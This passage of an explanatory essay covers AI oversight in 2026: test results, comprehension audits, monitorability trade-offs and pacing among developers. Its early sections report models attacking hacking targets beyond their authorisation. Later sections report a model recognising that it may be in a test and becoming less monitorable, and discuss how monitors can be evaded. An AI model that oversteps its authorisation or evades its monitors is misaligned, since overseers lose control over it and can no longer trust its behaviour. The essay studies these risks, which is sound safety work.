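After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would stay within its authorised target. The test paired extremely hard hacking problems with an easier target nearby that the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra in 0%. The system card gives 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort.

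Astra solved only 1.3% of the assigned problems, so it had a strong incentive to try the easier target. It is also a better hacker than Sol, so lack of ability probably wasn't why it held back. This is good evidence that Astra's behaviour had improved, at least on this kind of task.

OpenAI warns that the result doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world, because the test covered only two planted services in unusually hard hacking problems. Even for similar tasks, a count of zero doesn't rule out rare failures. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a single violation on any possible input means the system is not aligned. No finite number of tests can show that a system with unlimited possible inputs meets that standard.

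Another test of Astra gave a less reassuring result. The UK AI Security Institute simulated hard hacking problems in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra carried out attacks outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies.

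No real system was at risk in these simulations, and Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that its surroundings might be fake. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. If a model attacks only targets it correctly identifies as simulated, these figures overstate the danger. But test results understate the danger of a model that behaves well only when it identifies its situation as a possible test, a weakness that OpenAI's test shares.

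OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 of Sol's. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags.

### How a discovery gets out

Even a perfect sandbox limits only what the system does itself. If the system designs a molecule and a chemist makes it, the chemist has carried the discovery out of the sandbox. Sheth and colleagues describe a system that makes a series of mostly harmless scientific discoveries, then one that helps somebody create a dangerous biological agent. It is hard to tell in advance which discovery will be dangerous.

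Overseers could stop this by letting nothing out. Alfonseca and colleagues imagine putting the machine in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, and point out that people would then give up its enormous potential benefits. For example, nobody could use a cure that the system had found but could not report.

A narrower channel is a possible compromise, since a system that can answer only yes or no has little room to persuade or manipulate its overseers. But a discovery can be very short. A chain of ten amino acids, with 20 possibilities for each, is one of about ten trillion sequences, so specifying it takes only 44 bits, less than a computer normally uses to store a six-letter word. Any channel that can transmit a useful peptide of this length can also transmit a harmful one.

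Overseers can add another barrier between reading a result and using it. For instance, they might show a new sequence only to a small group, who could test it in a secure laboratory before anyone else saw it. This barrier restricts people and depends on their cooperation. It also has to be in place early, because a laboratory can't make its staff forget a sequence, even if it destroys the sample. Before anybody knows what a result does, overseers may therefore have to decide who can read it.

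## Can people keep up with the volume of discoveries?

Overseers who decide which results may leave a laboratory have to read them first, and they might not have time to read them all even if they could understand every one. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI-written work could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts can't understand. Their concern is AI research itself, where people increasingly approve code and experiments they didn't write.

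### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's share was above 80% in May 2026, and that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code exaggerate the productivity gain, but a reviewer still has to read the lines. If reviewing a colleague's code took half an hour a day in 2024, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take four hours.

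Suppose a code change takes four hours to write and one hour to review. An AI that wrote it instantly would make the whole job only five times faster, because the hour of review would remain. To go faster, a company would have to review less carefully or let AI do the reviewing too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the constraint at Anthropic.

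The amount of code doesn't show who directs the work, so in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic rated how far Claude had taken over different research tasks. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do all that without understanding the work. The 26% is a rough figure because Claude itself rated how automated the tasks were. Anthropic drew up about 15,000 of them from its internal records, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by the Chinese news site IT之家.

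OpenAI has published similar measurements, including how often its agents succeed at research tasks of different lengths and how often people have to step in. According to Bodkin and colleagues, none of the figures from either company measures whether staff understand the work. A person may step in because they have read the code, or only because the result looked wrong.

People already see very little of what Anthropic's agents do. IT之家 reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and that an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 21,000. Other monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and human reviewers see about 50 of those, or one in 2,000.

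### What people learn when AI does the work

This worry is much older than AI agents. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails, which she called an irony of automation. Later research examined automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of this bias.

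In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI help affects learning. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave a random half of them an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they could debug code, read it and explain the concepts behind it. People need the same skills to check AI-written code.

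The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale. Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, but it is closer to 15%. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.738, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation, with a p-value of 0.010. If scores follow a bell curve, the average programmer without AI would beat about 77% of the AI group. The gap was largest in debugging. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

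More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, although Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes them as mostly junior. The group without AI did better at every level of experience.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
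| Asked questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people in the last row spent only four and a half minutes longer than those in the first and scored more than twice as high. But there were only two of them, and everyone chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have been the ones who asked more questions.

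A quiz taken within the hour can't measure what happens to experts over months or years, but there is some evidence from medicine. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study in which endoscopists' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began working with AI. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

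### How agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents damages the abilities overseers need. A user trying to get a job done must also approve the agent's steps and foresee what could go wrong. The agent asks for permission so often that people stop reading what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. The record of its plans, reasoning and tool use also grows faster than anyone can read it.

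People cope with the volume by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers may assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Since they seldom have to step in, they lose track of what the agent is doing and are poorly prepared to help when something breaks. Careless approval could also affect later models, because developers train them on human feedback.

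Mitchell and colleagues want agents to pause at important decisions and help a returning overseer catch up. They also want employers to rotate staff and keep them in practice. Their case is stronger for fatigue than for lasting loss of skills, where much of the evidence comes from essay writing, surveys and older kinds of automation. The pauses have to be selective. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and two of the requests matter. If it asked only ten times, including those two, the overseer could spend 20 times as long on each. But somebody has to work out which requests matter, and that is hardest when the agent is doing something new.

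### Fewer comments on longer changes

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in 2,135 open-source AI projects. They compared pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from early 2024 with those from the nine months to June 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests carried some trace of AI authorship. The true share is higher, because many tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code as in early 2024.

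The share of changes that a person reviewed hardly changed, staying at about 80% for changes with no trace of AI. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with a trace, but that gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more contributors. The amount that reviewers wrote did change. The first row below gives the published rates, and the other two follow from the published counts.

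| Changes that a person reviewed | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, AI used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, but comments per change fell by only about a quarter. Most of the decline in comments per line therefore came from changes getting longer, which fits the argument about volume. But comments are an imperfect measure of attention. The code may have needed fewer corrections, or reviewers may have asked an AI their questions instead.

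Accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes got the least attention. People reviewed about 20% of their changes in June 2026, down from roughly half in early 2024. In projects active throughout that period, the June figure was 44%, so much of the apparent fall came from different projects entering the sample.

### How much must an overseer understand?

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, propose a minimum, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. To stay above it, a person must be able to:

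- find unsupported steps and contradictions in an answer that sounds right
- rebuild the reasoning under time pressure, without help from the AI
- recognise when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stop or call for help

Strength in one of these can't make up for weakness in another. A software engineer doesn't have to remember every command, but has to know what must always be true of the program and how it could fail.

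Lin and colleagues argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly. On ordinary days the AI makes up for whatever its user doesn't understand, so the gap in understanding shows only in a crisis. More accurate AI may make this worse, because people get less practice at dealing with failures. This plausibly explains why the problem stays hidden, but they don't measure a sharp threshold or give a number for it.

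Employers should regularly test people without AI, for instance by asking engineers to diagnose a planted bug. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) supports this, arguing that data on how people use AI can't show whether they are still acquiring skills. If an employee fails, the employer should change how they work with the AI, narrow their role or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it.

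The law also requires understanding but doesn't specify how much. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, quoted in the *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024), requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these requirements were to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from August 2027 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

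"High-risk" refers to particular uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. AI research isn't one of them, so Article 14 does little to ensure that a laboratory's staff understand what their agents build.

### Examining the people behind the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to fill this gap. An independent auditor selects a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to a training method. The contribution may include hundreds of edits by AI agents, but the people who directed the work and accepted the result have to answer for it. Auditors choose some contributions because they are important or new, some because nobody seems to have read them closely, and some at random.

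The people responsible get short notice of a meeting that resembles a thesis defence. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. At least one of them must be able to answer each important question, to a depth that depends on the subject:

| Understanding required | Subject |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the software behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
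| Good familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the causes of its behaviour |

If the team fails, the laboratory must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including internal releases, until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. If the gap is in a less important area, the team gets a conditional pass with a deadline.

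In one fictional example, a team builds software that trains many versions of a model and automatically passes on the best one. The team leader says the software leaves out any run that stopped early. In fact, the code fills in a stopped run's missing scores with the median of the others, so an unfinished model could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails. In another example, an engineer can't explain an odd test result but can describe what they did about it and why. That team passes, with advice to be more rigorous.

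The bottom row of the table matters most for new structure. A team could pass its audit while its model relied on a concept that nobody understood, because Bodkin and colleagues don't expect staff to know more about a model's internal workings than the field does. Their audits are meant to handle the volume of discoveries and don't help with alien or unfamiliar concepts.

No leading laboratory has tried them yet. People may cheat, since in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies about a quarter of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. Asking questions live and at short notice should make cheating harder.

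### What a random sample can miss

If a share p of contributions is not understood, the chance that n random audits include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, the chance of finding at least one case is about 64% with 50 audits and about 95% with 150. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time. At that rate, 150 audits would take about 6,800 hours. The formula also assumes that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognise it only 70% of the time, the chance with 150 audits drops to about 88%.

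A small random audit can reveal a widespread problem, but it will probably miss a single dangerous case. Suppose a laboratory completes 10,000 contributions in a year. Its staff don't understand 200 of them, and one of those 200 is dangerous. A random audit of 150 contributions will include three of the 200 on average, but it has only a 1.5% chance of including the dangerous one. To raise that chance to 95%, auditors would have to examine 9,500 contributions.

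Auditors can improve their chances of finding a danger by concentrating on risky contributions. If they knew the danger was in a group of 500 contributions, auditing 150 of them would give them a 30% chance of finding it. But they would have to know what makes a contribution risky, and a new kind of danger may look like routine work.

### Letting AI review AI

An AI reviewer can read everything. At Anthropic, Claude checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a substantial gain, because skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but about two-thirds would still have got through.

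Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who said that staff now have to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what another has written. Roon said people were still reading the code only a generation or so of models earlier.

Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as an extra safeguard but not as a substitute for human understanding, at least until someone can prove that AI review is adequate. People also need to understand the reviewing software. Even a correct AI review doesn't prepare anyone to diagnose a system failure a month later. That seems right for any system that people must be able to repair or shut down safely, but it is less persuasive for a routine change that they can easily undo.

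AI can also help people decide what to read. Suppose 100 of 10,000 changes are faulty and people have time to read 500. If they pick at random, they will see about five of the faulty ones. If an AI ranks the changes by risk and puts 80 of the faulty ones in its top 500, they can read those 500 and see all 80. But if the AI mistakes a new kind of fault for good work, people who read only the top 500 will never see that fault. They should therefore spend some of their reading time on changes chosen at random.

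Developers can test an AI reviewer by directing another AI to sabotage an experiment and checking whether the reviewer notices. This measures how well the reviewer catches the kinds of sabotage that somebody has thought of. When two AI reviewers disagree, a debate between them might help a person decide which is right, but only if that person has time to listen. If there are too many disagreements for people to hear, the developer may have to slow the work down.

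## What does oversight cost in capability?

Oversight can slow a developer down. It can also make a system less accurate if the system has to produce solutions that people can check, and it can require more computing power if the system has to reason in text. A developer that accepts these drawbacks may fall behind rivals that don't.

### The price of checkable answers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained two language models to play a game with school maths problems. The smaller model, the verifier, learned to judge whether a solution was correct. The larger model, the prover, earned reward when the verifier accepted its solution, which had to be correct when it played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the game. The verifier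 became harder to fool, and people with little time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions.

The helpful prover also became more accurate, but its accuracy peaked below that of a model trained only to get the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. But when a model was trained only for right answers, people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes checking heavily optimised solutions as less optimised ones.

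A calculation with invented numbers shows where the tax comes from. Suppose a model can solve problems tersely or step by step.

| Style | Right | Share of right solutions the verifier accepts | Right and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Step by step | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |

Training that rewards only correct answers favours the terse style. If the reward also depends on whether solutions are accepted, training favours the step-by-step style, and accuracy falls by five points. The drop hurts people who would have used the answers unchecked, but people who use only accepted solutions get 50% more of them.

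These were small problems and, by the standards of late 2026, weak models. Developers can now also let a system search freely and make the result checkable afterwards. After OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof, writing and verifying it in Lean took only 19% as long as finding it had. But a version written for readers may differ from the argument that the computer checked, as it did for that proof.

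### The price of reasoning in text

Looped transformers run the same blocks several times before writing a token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, reports studies in which they matched the performance of ordinary transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power. At those rates, a developer that refused to use looping would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance.

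That range probably overstates what developers give up by keeping reasoning readable. A developer might use only a few loops and keep most of the text, since long problems would still require written steps. But developers have another commercial reason to hide reasoning besides saving compute. Kahn points out that rivals can train their own models on a system's written reasoning, which is harder if part of it never appears.

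Guan and colleagues, whose tests OpenAI used on GPT-6 Astra, found a milder trade-off, which they call a monitorability tax. Instead of a large model that reasons briefly, a developer can use a smaller model that reasons for longer and performs as well. The longer reasoning is easier to monitor but takes more compute in total. In an invented example, the large model uses 10 units of compute per token and writes 1,000 tokens, while the small one uses 3 units per token and writes 5,000. Total compute rises from 10,000 units to 15,000, a tax of 50%.

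Replacing a larger model with a smaller one that reasons for longer works only if the smaller model can do the task at all. A developer's strongest model may make discoveries that no smaller model would make however long it reasoned, and those discoveries are the most likely to be new to people. The developer can't use a smaller model to make the reasoning behind them easier to monitor.

Reading the text also uses compute and can interrupt work. OpenAI monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, and says this has a "significant compute cost". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that safety checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review a paused action and continue. When software calls the model directly, the task stops.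 These interruptions matter more to a scientist whose agent has been running for days than to someone with a quick question.

### The price of waiting

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place.

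Anthropic announced a longer delay in November, without an incident to prompt it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

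Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that improves the capabilities of future models. Amodei proposes that companies should eventually wait 60 to 90 days. Forecasters have estimated how much these measures would slow AI down:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
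| A 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| A 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

The first estimate is a median from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that responded to Amodei in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The others come from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, which uses the group's latest model of AI progress. A waiting period has a limited effect because researchers keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The total delay is still longer than one waiting period because the wait applies again to each new model.

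Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. Olle Häggström, a critic of Anthropic, is harsher about the company's offer of 14 days. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing down to 85.

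These estimates measure only how much time the world gains. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the benefit doesn't depend on when anyone reaches superintelligence. Two weeks may be long enough to find a serious fault in a new model before it helps to build the next one. But two weeks isn't long enough for people to learn many new concepts, since physicists couldn't understand the detector designs in half a year.

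### Does understanding help or hinder discovery?

Hughes and colleagues partly dispute the assumption behind all these trade-offs, that oversight reduces capability. They argue that for superhuman AI to be useful as well as safe, people should guide it towards knowledge they can understand and benefit from, since discoveries nobody can learn from are of little use. They also expect this guidance to help the search, because there are vastly more possible designs than worthwhile ones, and a system that aims for what people value can ignore most of the possibilities.

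Sheth and colleagues see a conflict between creativity and control. An open-ended system has no fixed objective, so it can reach solutions that nobody could have specified, but it is also hard to steer towards results that are reliably valuable or safe. Rules that work at first may also stop working as the system gains skills and its environment changes, so people have to keep revising them.

Neither view holds everywhere. The diabetes drug metformin shows that a discovery can be extremely useful without being fully understood. But people lose the ability to build on such a discovery in the way physicists could build on the new method of entangling photons once they understood it.

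Some limits prevent the discoveries people wanted. MONA, which rewards only steps that an overseer approves of in advance, would probably have ruled out AlphaGo's Move 37. A limited environment can also end discovery. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. It kept acquiring new skills for about a month, then novelty began to level off because the tasks weren't varied enough and the network was too small. Other limits reduce capability very little. The rules of Go confined AlphaGo to legal moves, and Hughes and colleagues credit those rules with making its search manageable.

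The effect of oversight on capability depends largely on how expensive it is to test a candidate. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 drugs, of which ten work. Chemists understand the reasoning behind 300 of them, including six of the ten. A laboratory that can afford only 100 tests will find, on average, one working drug if it picks at random from all 1,000, but two if it picks from the 300. A laboratory that can afford to test all 1,000 will find all ten, and would miss four of them if it tested only the drugs the chemists understand.

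Insisting that people understand a system's results helps when tests are slow, expensive or dangerous, as they are with new medicines. It sacrifices the most capability when tests are reliable and easy to run, as they are in mathematics with a proof checker. But those are also the cases where people can most safely do without understanding, at least if they only need to know whether a result is correct.

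### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The argument about what to give up for capability became public in September 2026, when The Information reported that Astra was a looped transformer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the design was "potentially reckless", noting that investigators had relied on the models' written reasoning to work out what happened in the Hugging Face incident.

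Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's computation was at most twice as deep as GPT-4's. In a passage quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, he said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons other than changes to the design. Adler wrote before this reply and didn't know how limited any looping was.

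Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and once worked at OpenAI, answered that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications. Both men had signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that called for preserving readable reasoning, but they disagreed about how dangerous this step was. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were likewise less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent.

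In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was harder for monitors to oversee than its predecessor, as the critics had feared, but OpenAI was quite confident that the design hadn't caused the model's greater control over its reasoning. Outsiders can't check this while OpenAI keeps the design secret.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model better aligned than its predecessor. It regards alignment as the main protection against harm and monitoring as an extra layer. It notes that most of the evidence of evasion came from tests in which the model was instructed to evade its monitors. This argument is reasonable if the evidence of alignment is strong. But when Apollo Research tested Astra for deception, the model's reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test in about half of the samples at maximum effort. Apollo therefore didn't consider low rates of misbehaviour in its tests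 substantial evidence either way. Apollo noticed this problem only because it could read the reasoning. If reasoning becomes less informative, developers will also find it harder to tell whether good behaviour in a test is genuine.

The company has promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. It would accept alternatives to reading the chain of thought, such as monitoring a model's activations. But the system card doesn't specify the limit or who would decide that a model had crossed it. A numerical limit would also need tests that a model couldn't manipulate. When asked, Astra could make itself less monitorable but apparently not more, so it probably couldn't pass such a test just by trying to look transparent.

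### What developers disclose

Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 against their five measurements of monitorability. All three companies fully disclosed how much a monitor gains from reading a model's reasoning. On the other four measurements (outside access to the reasoning and the model's design, readability, faithfulness and the share of harmful acts that monitors miss), each disclosed only part of what Davies and Bearman wanted. For example, a company might report results for only one kind of task or publish summaries instead of raw data.

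Even the full disclosures are hard to compare, because each company uses its own tasks and definitions. The companies also have legitimate reasons to keep some information private. Rivals could copy a model's reasoning or design, and the raw reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would therefore give access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. Several developers set a precedent in early 2026 by sharing raw reasoning with the testing organisation METR. Davies and Bearman also want outsiders with deeper access to repeat the audit, because most of the published results come from the developers' own tests.

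### Why a developer may give up what it wants to keep

Davies and Bearman think most leading developers value monitorability, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without knowing that its competitors will do the same. Suppose there are two developers and dropping readable reasoning saves a developer 3 units. Dropping it also makes a serious accident more likely, so both developers lose 2 units on average, because an accident at one company would harm the whole industry. The table shows the first developer's result.

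| | The other keeps readable reasoning | The other drops it |
|---|---|---|
| The first keeps it | 0 | −2 |
| The first drops it | 1 | −1 |

Each developer gains 1 by dropping readable reasoning, whatever the other does, so both drop it and end up at −1, although both would have preferred 0. Neither has to be careless or dishonest for this to happen.

A penalty of more than 1 unit for dropping readable reasoning would reverse the choice. Disclosure could create such a penalty if customers or regulators responded to it. Disclosure could also let developers make conditional promises, such as keeping reasoning readable for as long as their rivals do, because each could see whether the others had complied. But Davies and Bearman acknowledge that publicity may not be enough. OpenAI reported Astra's lower monitorability, received a lot of criticism and still released the model.

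Stronger proposals would put more of the burden on developers. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Greenblatt and colleagues that developers report the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps, and that outsiders verify the figure. Shah and Dragan say a developer that moves away from written reasoning should first show that its model hasn't become harder to monitor. Under either rule, Adler and Pachocki would have had more definite information to argue about than a news report and a social media post.

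In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. The statement they signed, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Amodei warned in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can resist this pressure for a while.

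An agreement among US companies would still leave them competing with Chinese companies, which Amodei estimates are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland's group thinks making the risks very small will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China.
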